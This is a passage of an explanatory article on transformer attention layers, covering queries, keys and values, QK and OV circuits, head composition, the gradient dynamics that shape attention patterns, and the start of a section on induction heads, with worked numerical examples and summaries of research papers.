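# What transformer attention layers learn to attend to, and how attention patterns are interpreted

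## What does an attention layer compute?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in 2017. A transformer processes all the positions of a text in parallel, and its attention layers carry information from one position to another. When a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", attention layers have carried the information that "keys" is plural past the singular "cabinet" to where the model predicts the verb.

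Designers fix the form of an attention layer's calculation, and training on a large amount of text adjusts the numbers in it to improve the model's predictions. Because nobody programs what the layer should pick out, what a trained layer picks out is an open question that takes some care to answer. The answer is also relevant to the claim that users must tell a language model explicitly what to analyse.

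Attention is older than the transformer. Early translation networks compressed each source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and they translated long sentences badly. According to *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, Bahdanau and colleagues addressed this by letting the network draw on all the source words at every step, with a different weighting each time. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) created the transformer by keeping the weighting and removing the step-by-step network around it.

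### Tokens and the residual stream

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, sometimes split in odd places. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention in a model from the AI company Anthropic, mentions that the model receives "interpretability" as "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 as "1" and "776".

The model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

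A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which work on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities for the next token. Without attention layers, the model could predict each token only from the one just before it. It could still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", an example that Elhage and colleagues give.

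### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel. A head has four matrices of parameters, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head first multiplies it by three of the matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \quad k_i = W_K x_i, \quad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These are the query, the key and the value of position $i$. The query is usually described as what a position looks for, the key as what it offers for matching, and the value as what it passes on if another position attends to it. Each is a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers.

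The rest takes three lines. Here $i$ is the position that receives information and $j$ a position that supplies it:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$$

$$\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$$

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The first line gives the attention score. The dot product multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the two vectors point the same way. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The third line uses those weights to take a weighted average of the values, and $W_O$ converts the average into a vector with the right number of entries to add to the residual stream at position $i$.

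Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot products by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query, to keep the softmax from becoming nearly all-or-nothing. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. For $d = 128$, its typical size is about 11, and a gap of 11 between two scores makes one weight about 60,000 times the other. The gradients used in training then almost vanish. After the division, a typical gap is closer to 1, which makes one weight about 2.7 times the other.

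### A forward pass by hand

As an example, we can compute one head's output at "smiled" in the text "Aunt Sally smiled", treating each word as one token. The numbers are invented and the vectors are much shorter than in a real model, but the arithmetic is the same. We use $d = 4$ and a query at "smiled" of (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Position | Key | Dot product | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight | Value |
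|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| Sally | (1, 0, 3, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| smiled | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 10) |

Each score is the dot product divided by $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The average of the values is then

$$0.67 \cdot (10, 0) + 0.24 \cdot (0, 10) + 0.09 \cdot (10, 10) = (7.6, 3.3)$$

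Suppose the residual stream has six numbers and this head's $W_O$ places its two results in the last two slots. The head then adds (0, 0, 0, 0, 7.6, 3.3) to the vector at "smiled". A later layer that reads those two slots gets a blend that came mostly from "Aunt".

If the score of "smiled" rises from 0 to 2 and the other scores stay the same, the weight on "Aunt" drops from 0.67 to 0.42, although neither its key nor its score has changed. Because the weights must sum to 1, each one depends on more than the two tokens it connects. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) present a method that breaks a score down into its causes. They acknowledge that this is a limitation of their method, since explaining why a head attended to one position may also require explaining why it didn't attend to the others.

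### The causal mask

In a language model that generates text, a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Aunt Sally smiled", "smiled" can draw on all three positions because it comes last, while "Sally" can draw only on "Aunt" and itself. Vaswani and colleagues set every forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its exponential, and so its weight, zero. If the query at "Sally" had scores of 2 and 1 for the two permitted positions, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27, regardless of the original score for "smiled".

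The mask is needed because the model trains on every position of a text at once, predicting token 2 from token 1, token 3 from tokens 1 and 2, and so on. Without the mask, the head at position 2 could copy token 3, which the model is supposed to predict.

With a causal mask, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "the bank of the river", the vector at "bank" therefore cannot contain information from "river" in any layer, and the model can combine the two words only at "river" or later. Similarly, if a document comes before a question, the vectors for the document cannot contain information from the question, so it can matter where an instruction appears in a prompt.

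Apart from the mask, the three formulas don't depend on word order. If two earlier tokens swap places and keep their vectors, their weights swap with them and the output stays the same. Models therefore need a separate signal for position. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine waves to the embeddings. Many later models use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle based on its position, so the score also reflects the distance between the two tokens.

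### Many heads in one layer

A single head produces one weighted average per position. If information about a token's subject is at one position and information about its tense is at another, that average mixes the two. For this reason, Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer eight heads. Each head has queries, keys and values of 64 numbers, and the residual stream has 512 numbers per position.

"Attention Is All You Need" concatenates the results of the eight heads and multiplies the combined vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into eight blocks, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products. Heads in the same layer therefore don't interact. Each computes its own contribution from the same input, and the layer's output is the sum of these contributions. This is why researchers can study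 a head as a unit.

Current models have many more heads. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a fairly small model, meant to run on a user's own device, that has 1,664 heads, 32 in each of its 52 layers. The model differs from the textbook design in two ways. Each head in a layer has its own queries, but the 32 heads share two sets of keys and values, sixteen heads to a set. In three out of four layers, heads can attend only to the most recent 2,048 tokens, which leaves 13 layers with access to the whole text.

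Neither change alters the formulas. In their survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that sharing keys and values leaves the softmax step unchanged, and that most methods which restrict a head to selected tokens still apply a softmax to the selection. Sharing is now the norm. Of the 101 model entries in LLM Architecture Gallery's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 65 use it in some form and only three keep the original arrangement.

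Linear attention is a bigger departure because each layer compresses the past into a running summary of fixed size. Tan and colleagues note that the model can no longer retrieve individual tokens directly from this summary. The layer also has no softmax weights over earlier tokens to inspect. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which only 12 of 48 layers use softmax attention, and 15 of the gallery's 101 entries mix softmax and linear attention. In such models, researchers can use attention weights to study only part of how information moves between positions.

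### Where a head attends and what it moves

Substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas makes the structure of a head plainer:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K)\, x_j / \sqrt{d}$$

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only as a product, and so do $W_O$ and $W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. The QK circuit takes two positions and returns a score for how strongly one should attend to the other. The OV circuit takes one position and returns the vector that the head contributes if it attends there. Doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ would leave the head's behavior unchanged, so a query vector by itself means little.

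A head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why we need to explain separately where a head attends and what information it moves. In a poem, the head attended from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". On the QK side, they found that an "-ea" sound at the end of a line matched a line break that followed an "ee" sound. On the OV side, they found only copying, with a line break at the attended position making the model more likely to produce a line break. Someone who saw only the attention weights might guess that the head moves information about rhymes, and someone who saw only the OV circuit would miss the role of rhyme.

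The separation causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues found in very small models. For example, a head can attend back to "keep" from "in" or "at" to help complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The information it moves depends only on the token it attends to, here "keep", so it must raise the odds of both "mind" and "bay" in either case. Because the head cannot take all three words into account at once, it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

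Elhage and colleagues make the division exact with a thought experiment in which we run a model that has only attention layers, record every attention weight, and then run it again with the weights frozen at those values. In the second run, the heads use only multiplication and addition, with no softmax, so the final scores are a linear function of the input tokens (if we set aside a normalisation step that real models include). Everything nonlinear about such a model is therefore in how it chooses where to attend. This makes analysis easier, but an account that takes the attention weights as given may leave out the hard part. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Aunt" with "Sally" because it attended to an earlier "Sally", which is true but doesn't explain why the model attended there and not to some other word.

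### How one head uses the output of another

Heads in the same layer ignore each other, but heads in different layers do not. Whatever an early head adds to the residual stream is part of the $x$ that every later head multiplies by its matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three forms by the matrix through which the earlier output enters:

- In Q-composition it enters through $W_Q$ and changes what the later head's query matches.
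- In K-composition it enters through $W_K$ and changes which positions match.
- In V-composition it enters through $W_V$ and changes what the later head moves.

Luger and colleagues traced a case of K-composition in a text about a trip to Zambia. When the model reached "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", one head in the middle layers put a weight of 0.87 on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", though nothing about that word explains the weight. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambia features at the position of "a" (a feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents something nameable). The later head responds to a country that does not fit its surroundings, and its keys responded to those features. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. That swap tests the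 query side. The evidence for the link to the earlier head is that it writes the same features that the later head's keys respond to. This is good evidence, but it does not come from an intervention.

Strictly speaking, a head attends to a position rather than a word, and the vector at that position may hold a good deal of information from other positions. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for identifying the small signals in these vectors that cause a later head to attend where it does.

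In V-composition, a later head copies information that an earlier head has already moved, and their attention weights multiply. If the later head gives position 5 a weight of 0.5, and the earlier head at position 5 gave position 2 a weight of 0.8, then the pair gives position 2 a weight of 0.4. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it can do what neither head does alone. For example, if the earlier head attends to the subject and the later head attends to the previous clause, the pair attends to the subject of the previous clause. In the two-layer model they studied, virtual heads hardly affected the predictions. K-composition mattered far more because it produced heads that look up earlier repetitions. They guessed that virtual heads would matter more in larger models.

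### Attention weights are not parameters

Attention weights are activations, values that the model computes as it processes a text and that are no longer needed afterward. They are often confused with parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because most writing about neural networks calls parameters "weights". In their table of notation, Elhage and colleagues list $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ as parameters and the attention pattern, the full table of a head's attention weights on one input, as an activation.

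In the model that *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes, the $W_Q$ of one head contains 128 × 6,656 numbers, about 852,000, which are the same for every prompt. The head's attention pattern depends on the prompt. It has 55 entries for a prompt of ten tokens and 500,500 for a prompt of a thousand, and changing one word early in the prompt may change many of them.

Training therefore changes the four matrices rather than storing a rule such as "give 'Aunt' a weight of 0.67". The gradient of the error with respect to each score determines how the matrices change. The trained matrices then produce attention weights even for text that was not in the training data. In ordinary use, a prompt changes the attention weights but not the matrices. Saying that a model "learned to attend" to something during training is therefore a claim about the matrices, while saying that it "attended" to something in a given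 prompt is a claim about the attention weights, and the two claims need different evidence.

### The word "attention"

The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* opens by comparing the technique to human attention, which lets people focus on relevant stimuli and filter out distractions. The two are alike only in that both are selective. A person searching a drawer for a passport has a purpose that determines what is relevant, and can abandon it to look for a pen instead. Nothing in an attention head's formulas represents a purpose. For a head, "relevant" means having a high dot product, and training adjusted the model's weights so that high dot products occurred where they reduced prediction error.

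The model also has no single focus to direct. All 1,664 heads of the model above run at every token, each with its own pattern, whether or not their output is useful for the text. A high attention weight is therefore not evidence of interest, effort or intent, though this does not settle whether a whole model can pursue something like a goal. When researchers write that a head "looks for" a name, they mean that its query has a large dot product with the keys of names.

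## How does gradient descent decide what a head attends to?

Before training, a head's four matrices hold small random numbers, so all its scores are close to zero and it gives every permitted position about the same weight. Gradient descent turns this even spread into a selective pattern. For each batch of text, it computes how a small change in each parameter would change the prediction error, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error, with the learning rate setting the size of the move. A head's tendency to attend to names, subjects or rhymes must come from this gradient, which has a short formula for attention scores.

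### The gradient of an attention score

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive how this loss depends on each score in a single head. They begin with the weighted average of the values, before $W_O$ converts it:

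$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Let $u_i$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $z_i$. Each entry of $u_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises as the matching entry of $z_i$ grows, so moving $z_i$ against $u_i$ lowers the loss. Raising one attention weight adds a little more of that position's value to $z_i$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = u_i \cdot v_j = b_{ij}$$

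If $b_{ij}$ is negative, more attention to position $j$ would lower the loss. If it is positive, more attention would raise it.

Because the weights add up to one, a change in the score of position $j$ changes all of them:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ik}}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ik}(\delta_{jk} - \alpha_{ij})$$

Here $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same position and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each of these changes by its effect on the loss and adding them up gives the gradient of the score:

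$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \sum_k b_{ik}\,\alpha_{ik}(\delta_{jk} - \alpha_{ij}) = \alpha_{ij}\Big(b_{ij} - \sum_k \alpha_{ik} b_{ik}\Big)$$

The sum in the last bracket is the average of $b$, weighted by the head's current attention. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a position's score rises when its value reduces the error more than the current average does.

The gradient is also proportional to the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. With the same advantage over the average, a position with a weight of 0.001 gets a gradient 300 times smaller than one with a weight of 0.3. A head that has almost stopped attending to a position is therefore slow to return to it. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, points out that the gradients for one query add up to zero across positions. Training can only move attention from some positions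 to others.

### One step in numbers

We return to "The keys to the cabinet", without its articles, and assume that a single head at "cabinet" determines whether the model predicts "are" or "is". To keep the arithmetic short, we use the two entries of $z_i$ directly as the model's scores for these two tokens. The value at "keys" gives "are" a higher score, the value at "cabinet" gives "is" a higher score, and the value at "to" gives both the same score.

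With equal weights of 1/3, the values cancel, so each token gets a probability of 0.5. The correct answer is "are", so $u_i$, the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, is (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5).

| Position | Value | $b$ | Gradient of the score | New score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cabinet | (−0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.27 |
| to | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
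| keys | (0.6, −0.6) | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

The average of $b$ is zero, so each gradient is a third of $b$. A step with a learning rate of 1 moves the scores from zero to the values in the fifth column, and the softmax turns these into the new weights. The probability of "are" rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

This example moves the scores directly, whereas in training the gradient passes on through the queries and keys to $W_Q$ and $W_K$. For the query, Agarwal and colleagues' derivation gives

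$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}\, k_j$$

The query at "cabinet" thus moves toward the key of "keys" and away from the key of "cabinet". But every position in every text uses the same $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the step also raises the scores of other tokens whose keys resemble that of "keys", perhaps other plural nouns. If attending to those tokens is unhelpful elsewhere, gradients from other texts counteract this change. Training therefore favors preferences that lower the loss on balance across many texts, so a head can learn a fairly general rule even though each update comes from particular sentences.

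### How attention and values reinforce each other

The same step of gradient descent changes the values. Position $j$ affects the loss through every position $i$ that attends to it, so with learning rate $\eta$ its value moves by

$$\Delta v_j = -\eta \sum_i \alpha_{ij} u_i$$

The more attention a position receives, the more its value changes to suit the positions that attend to it. In the example, $u_i$ is about (−0.46, 0.46) after the first score step. A value step with a learning rate of 1 then changes the value of "cabinet" to (−0.48, 0.48), "to" to (0.15, −0.15) and "keys" to (0.78, −0.78). All three values move toward "are", but the value of "keys" moves furthest because it has the largest weight. If the weights were still equal, the values would all move by the same amount and the lead of "keys" would not grow.

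That lead affects the next score step, which brings the weights to 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46. The value of "to" now favours the right answer, with a $b$ of −0.12, but its score still falls because the head's average has dropped to −0.18, which makes "to" less helpful than the average.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. When a value helps a query, training increases the query's attention to it. The extra attention gives that query's error more influence over the value, which then becomes more helpful to the query. The QK circuit (where to attend) and the OV circuit (what to move), which the last section treated separately, therefore specialise together. The loop is limited because several positions may attend to the same token with different errors. If one error pushes the value up and another pushes it down, the value settles at a compromise.

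Agarwal and colleagues compare the loop with expectation-maximisation (EM), a classical method of sorting data points into clusters without knowing which point belongs where. EM alternates between dividing each point among the clusters, in proportion to how well each cluster fits it, and moving each cluster's centre toward its points, weighted by those shares. Attention weights resemble the shares, and values resemble the centres. The likeness is limited because gradient descent updates everything at once, and the values respond to errors sent back from the output, whereas EM's centres respond to data. Agarwal and colleagues offer EM as an analogy and do not claim that training maximises any likelihood over values. According to Oursland, the gradients contain true EM shares if the softmax is part of the loss itself, as at the model's final output. In an attention layer, he argues, the softmax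 sits inside the network, where positions compete for weight according to their usefulness to later layers, and only the form of the updates carries over.

Prompted by the analogy, Agarwal and colleagues trained one head to predict sequences of eight symbols in which the next symbol repeats the current one 30% of the time. In one version all parameters had the same learning rate, and in the other the value parameters had a rate ten times higher. The second version needed 430 steps on average to reach the loss that the first reached after 1,000, and its final accuracy was 24%, compared with 20% for the first. They did not test a higher rate for all parameters, which might have produced some of the same gain, so the result is weak evidence for the EM account in particular.

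### Equal accuracy with different attention

When a model's predictions are nearly right, $u_i$ is close to zero, so every $b_{ij}$ is also close to zero and the scores stop changing, whatever their values. If the OV circuit can reduce the loss quickly by itself, the head may therefore never develop a sharp pattern.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, tested this in a one-layer model. They used artificial texts in four classes, each with its own next token to predict. Ten "distinct" tokens occurred only in one class and so identified the next token, while ten "common" tokens occurred in all classes and carried no information about it. For example, in "cat sat on the mat" and "dog sat on the rug", "cat" and "dog" are distinct, and "sat" and "on" are common.

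They built the model in four versions. Since $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only as a product, a designer can train them separately or train their product as a single matrix. The same is true of $W_O$ and $W_V$. All four versions can represent the same functions, but gradient descent follows a different path in each. When two matrices are trained separately, the gradient of each is multiplied by the other, so their product behaves roughly like a single matrix whose learning rate grows during training.

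All four versions learned to predict almost perfectly. The two with a single OV matrix attended mostly to distinct tokens. The standard design, with two matrices in both circuits, often gave the right answer with little attention on the tokens that determined it. When Vashisht and Ramaswamy raised the learning rate of the QK circuit, attention in all versions shifted toward the distinct tokens.

A second experiment shows why. It fixed the share of attention on distinct tokens, trained only the OV circuit, and measured how much the loss would fall if the share went up slightly. With two OV matrices, the loss came close to zero at a share of 0.2, and by 0.4, raising the share further would have reduced the loss very little. With one OV matrix, the loss fell more slowly, so sharpening attention remained useful for longer.

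For a simplified version of the task, they could reduce training to two numbers that start at zero, a scale $\mu_{OV}$ for the OV circuit and a scale $\mu_{QK}$ for the QK circuit. The two are related by

$$\frac{d\mu_{QK}}{d\mu_{OV}} = c\, r\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{OV}$$

where $r$ is the QK learning rate divided by the OV learning rate, $\alpha$ is the share of attention on distinct tokens, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the data. As long as $\alpha$ stays away from 1, $\mu_{OV}$ grows in proportion to $\log t$ and $\mu_{QK}$ in proportion to $r \log^2 t$, where $t$ is training time. In simulations with five distinct and fifty common tokens per text, a ratio of 100 put nearly all attention on the five distinct tokens. A ratio of 0.01 left attention close to uniform, which gives those five only about 9%. The loss went to zero in both cases.

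They then used three real datasets with the relevant words annotated: HateXplain, for detecting hate speech; a subject-verb agreement task; and SQuAD, for answering questions about a passage. The models had one layer for the first two and six layers for SQuAD. In the faster version, the QK learning rate was 30 times the normal rate for HateXplain, 100 times for the agreement task and 20 times for SQuAD. "Focused" in the table is the percentage of examples in which a large part of the attention fell on relevant tokens.

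| Dataset | Test score, normal | Test score, faster QK | Focused, normal | Focused, faster QK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 55.7 | 56.9 | 0.0 | 43.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 92.4 | 93.4 | 41.7 | 76.9 |
| SQuAD | 56.1 | 56.9 | 12.7 | 43.0 |

Test scores rose by about one point, while the number of focused examples rose by about 30 to 44 points. An attention pattern therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, and diffuse attention does not mean that a model has failed to find the relevant words. This bears on the dispute over whether attention explains a model's output, though Vashisht and Ramaswamy caution that sharper attention need not be a more faithful explanation.

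### Why softmax attention concentrates

In the previous experiments, some tokens deserved more attention than others. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) asked whether attention would concentrate even if nothing in the task required it. They reduced a head to a set of values averaged with softmax weights, and let training adjust the values and the scores freely. Many combinations of values and scores solve this problem equally well, including some that average evenly over all positions.

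For logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, Varre and colleagues proved that the feedback loop still drives all the weight onto one position by the end of training. This is the position whose value pointed closest to the right direction at the start. It stays ahead throughout training, and the gaps between the values keep growing. They compare this process to the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which types with above-average fitness increase their share of a population and the rest decline.

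Two conditions are necessary for attention to concentrate fully. The first is a loss that keeps producing a gradient. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, since a probability can always get closer to 1, so the accumulated gradient grows without limit, although only like $\log t$. With squared error against a fixed target, the accumulated gradient levels off and attention concentrates only partly. The second condition is competition between positions. When Varre and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which sets each weight separately without making them add up to one, the concentration disappeared because positions were no longer compared with an average.

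This is compatible with the nearly uniform attention that Vashisht and Ramaswamy found at a ratio of 0.01, because the proof is about the limit of training, not how long training takes to get there. According to the growth rates above, a ratio one hundred times smaller requires $\log t$ to be ten times larger before the QK scale reaches the same size, and real training stops long before that.

Concentrating attention on a few tokens can make a model fragile. Varre and colleagues trained classifiers on texts in which each token alone identified the class, so a model could safely have spread its attention across them. In a model with one layer and one head, changing a single token was often enough to reverse the answer. Adding heads and layers reduced this weakness because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

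They also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models that earlier researchers had trained with matching settings, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention. On random samples of ordinary text, heads in the softmax model gave a much larger share of their attention to a single token. This is the best evidence so far that the effect matters in models of realistic size, though it compares finished models and does not follow their training.

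### What moves first, and what comes after

The score gradient contains the product of $u_i$ and $v_j$. If the output side of the model starts at zero, no error reaches the head, so $u_i$ and the score gradient are both zero, whatever the text contains.

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025) worked out exactly how gradient descent trains a model to detect a weak signal hidden in a few randomly placed tokens, with noise everywhere else. The output weights and the query both started at zero. The first step changed only the output weights, which picked up a faint trace of the signal from the average of all tokens. This trace was enough for the second step to turn the query toward the signal. With enough training examples, the alignment was nearly perfect. Under some learning rates and class proportions, however,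 the query turned the opposite way, so the head would attend least to the tokens it needed. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, so an early step can lead away from a useful attention pattern.

Selective attention helps in this task because it can detect weaker signals than a linear classifier can. For very long texts, Barnfield and colleagues proved that a suitable attention head can detect a signal a little stronger than $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ times the noise in each token along the signal's direction, where $L$ is the number of tokens. A linear classifier needs a signal that grows like $\sqrt{L}$. At 10,000 tokens, the first expression is about 4.3 and the second is 100.

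Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, followed training for longer and found that attention does not simply sharpen. They analysed a one-layer model trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. One token was much more common than the others, and all parameters started very small. Training then passed through four stages:

1. The embeddings and output weights grow along one shared direction, set by how common each token is, while $W_Q$ and $W_K$ stay near zero.
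2. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ grow exponentially, and every token attends increasingly to the most common token.
3. The embeddings of the rarer tokens shrink and separate from that of the common one, which weakens their attention to it.
4. Small differences in frequency among the rarer tokens open a new direction in the embeddings, and the cycle starts again with the next most common token.

In an experiment with four tokens, every position attended more to the most common token, which made up 75% of the text, between training steps 350 and 550. After that, the other tokens attended to it less. Chen and colleagues saw similar changes when they trained the same simplified model on Wikipedia articles and children's stories. In the Wikipedia run, the token "continue" came to attend to whitespace, then attended to it less, and finally attended mainly to itself.

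The second stage matters for interpreting attention patterns early in training. A head may favour a token because the token is common and therefore dominates the early gradients, regardless of what the text means.

### How heads come to differ

Gradient descent updates all heads in a layer by the same rule, so two heads that started with identical parameters would always receive identical gradients. Heads come to differ because they start from different random values. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied how these small initial differences grow. They used artificial sequences in which one token carried a signal, mixed from several hidden directions in varying proportions, and the other tokens were noise. The layer had to retrieve the signal-carrying token by averaging the outputs of its heads.

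At first, all the heads learned the average direction of the signal. They later split, first along the direction in which the signal varied most and then along weaker ones. In a simulation with 10,000-dimensional tokens, the shared phase began at about time 1 and the split at about time 10. Sagitova and colleagues also proved that the delay before the split grows with the logarithm of the dimension, because the initial differences between heads are smaller in higher dimensions and take longer to grow. During this delay, the heads look redundant, with no visible sign that they are about to split.

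With three hidden directions, eight standard softmax heads learned the eight possible combinations of signs, so each head responded to a mixture of all three directions. With a modified softmax that normalises across all heads together, the heads learned separate directions. On images of handwritten digits, standard heads similarly learned blends of several digits, while the modified heads learned recognisable single digits. A head may therefore respond to several things at once at least partly because of the softmax rather than the data.

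Extra heads also added noise in this model, because a standard head's weights must add up to one, so it cannot switch itself off when it has nothing useful to attend to. Variants that let a head's total fall below one performed better. Sagitova and colleagues note that earlier work found redundant heads harmless in a different solvable task, fitting linear relations given in the prompt. How much redundant heads hurt depends on the task and architecture, but heads emerged one after another in both settings.

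### Which circuit learns faster?

According to Vashisht and Ramaswamy, Tian and colleagues (2023) assumed in an influential analysis of one-layer transformers that the OV circuit learns faster than the QK circuit. Agarwal and colleagues report what seems to be the opposite, that attention often settles early while values continue to improve. Vashisht and Ramaswamy treat the relative speed of the two circuits as something an experimenter can change.

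Part of the disagreement arises because "faster" can mean different things. The OV side usually starts learning first, since scores get almost no gradient until the value and output weights carry some information. Barnfield and colleagues found this in their two-step analysis, and Chen and colleagues found it in their first stage. Likewise, in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's equation, $\mu_{QK}$ cannot grow while $\mu_{OV}$ is zero. Later the order can reverse, because $\log^2 t$ eventually outgrows $\log t$. The two recommendations about learning rates are also compatible, because Agarwal and colleagues raised the rate for values and measured how quickly the loss fell, while Vashisht and Ramaswamy raised it for queries and keys and measured where attention went.

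Accounts conflict over whether attention ever settles during training. The score gradient vanishes, and attention stops changing, when every position the head attends to is equally useful, when one position has all the weight, or when there is no error left. Agarwal and colleagues expect the first case to occur fairly early, and they cite small transformers whose attention maps looked unchanged while their predictions kept improving. In Varre and colleagues' model, equal usefulness is unstable and attention keeps sharpening. In Chen and colleagues' model, a pattern forms and dissolves several times. Each account is right about its own simplified model, but none establishes which course a head in a large model takes.

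### From one layer to a large model

The formula for the score gradient is exact at any depth, since it follows from the chain rule and the softmax alone. Predictions of how training proceeds are less certain, because most of the proofs assume one layer, very small steps and artificial data, and several leave out the residual stream or hold some of the matrices fixed.

In a deep model, the vectors that a head reads change throughout training because earlier layers are learning too. A token that was useless to attend to can become useful once an earlier head starts writing information there. Induction heads, which look up earlier repetitions, depend on an earlier head doing this. Other heads also affect the error that reaches a given head. If one of them already supplies the information that "keys" is plural, $u_i$ shrinks, and a second head gets a weaker gradient toward finding it. When sixteen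 heads share a set of keys and values, as in the 1,664-head model described earlier, each key and value changes in response to all sixteen.

Researchers could test the theories directly by recording $b_{ij}$ and its average while a large model trains and checking whether attention moves as predicted. Agarwal and colleagues propose this, but their experiments use a single head, and Vashisht and Ramaswamy's largest model has six layers.

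## How does training produce heads that look up earlier repetitions?

The best-understood case of learned attention is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text contains "A B" and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in their two-layer model, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then tracked them through the training of 34 models.

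Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's score (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head cannot rely on pairs that were common in the training text. A head that passes this test applies a general rule for using repetition, even though the prompt contains no instruction to do so.

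Researchers measure prefix matching with a sequence of $s$ random tokens followed by the same tokens again. They average the head's attention from each token in the second half to the token that came after its first occurrence:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1} \sum_{i=1}^{s-1} \alpha_{s+i,\; i+1}$$

A score of 1 means all of a head's attention goes to the right place. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores from 0.87 to 0.98 in eight small models. A random head would score about 0.01.

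### How two heads find a repetition

The first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which Olsson and colleagues used as a test text, repeats the name "Dursleys". Their model receives the end of the name as two tokens, "urs" and "leys". When "urs" comes up again, two heads in different layers work together to predict "leys":

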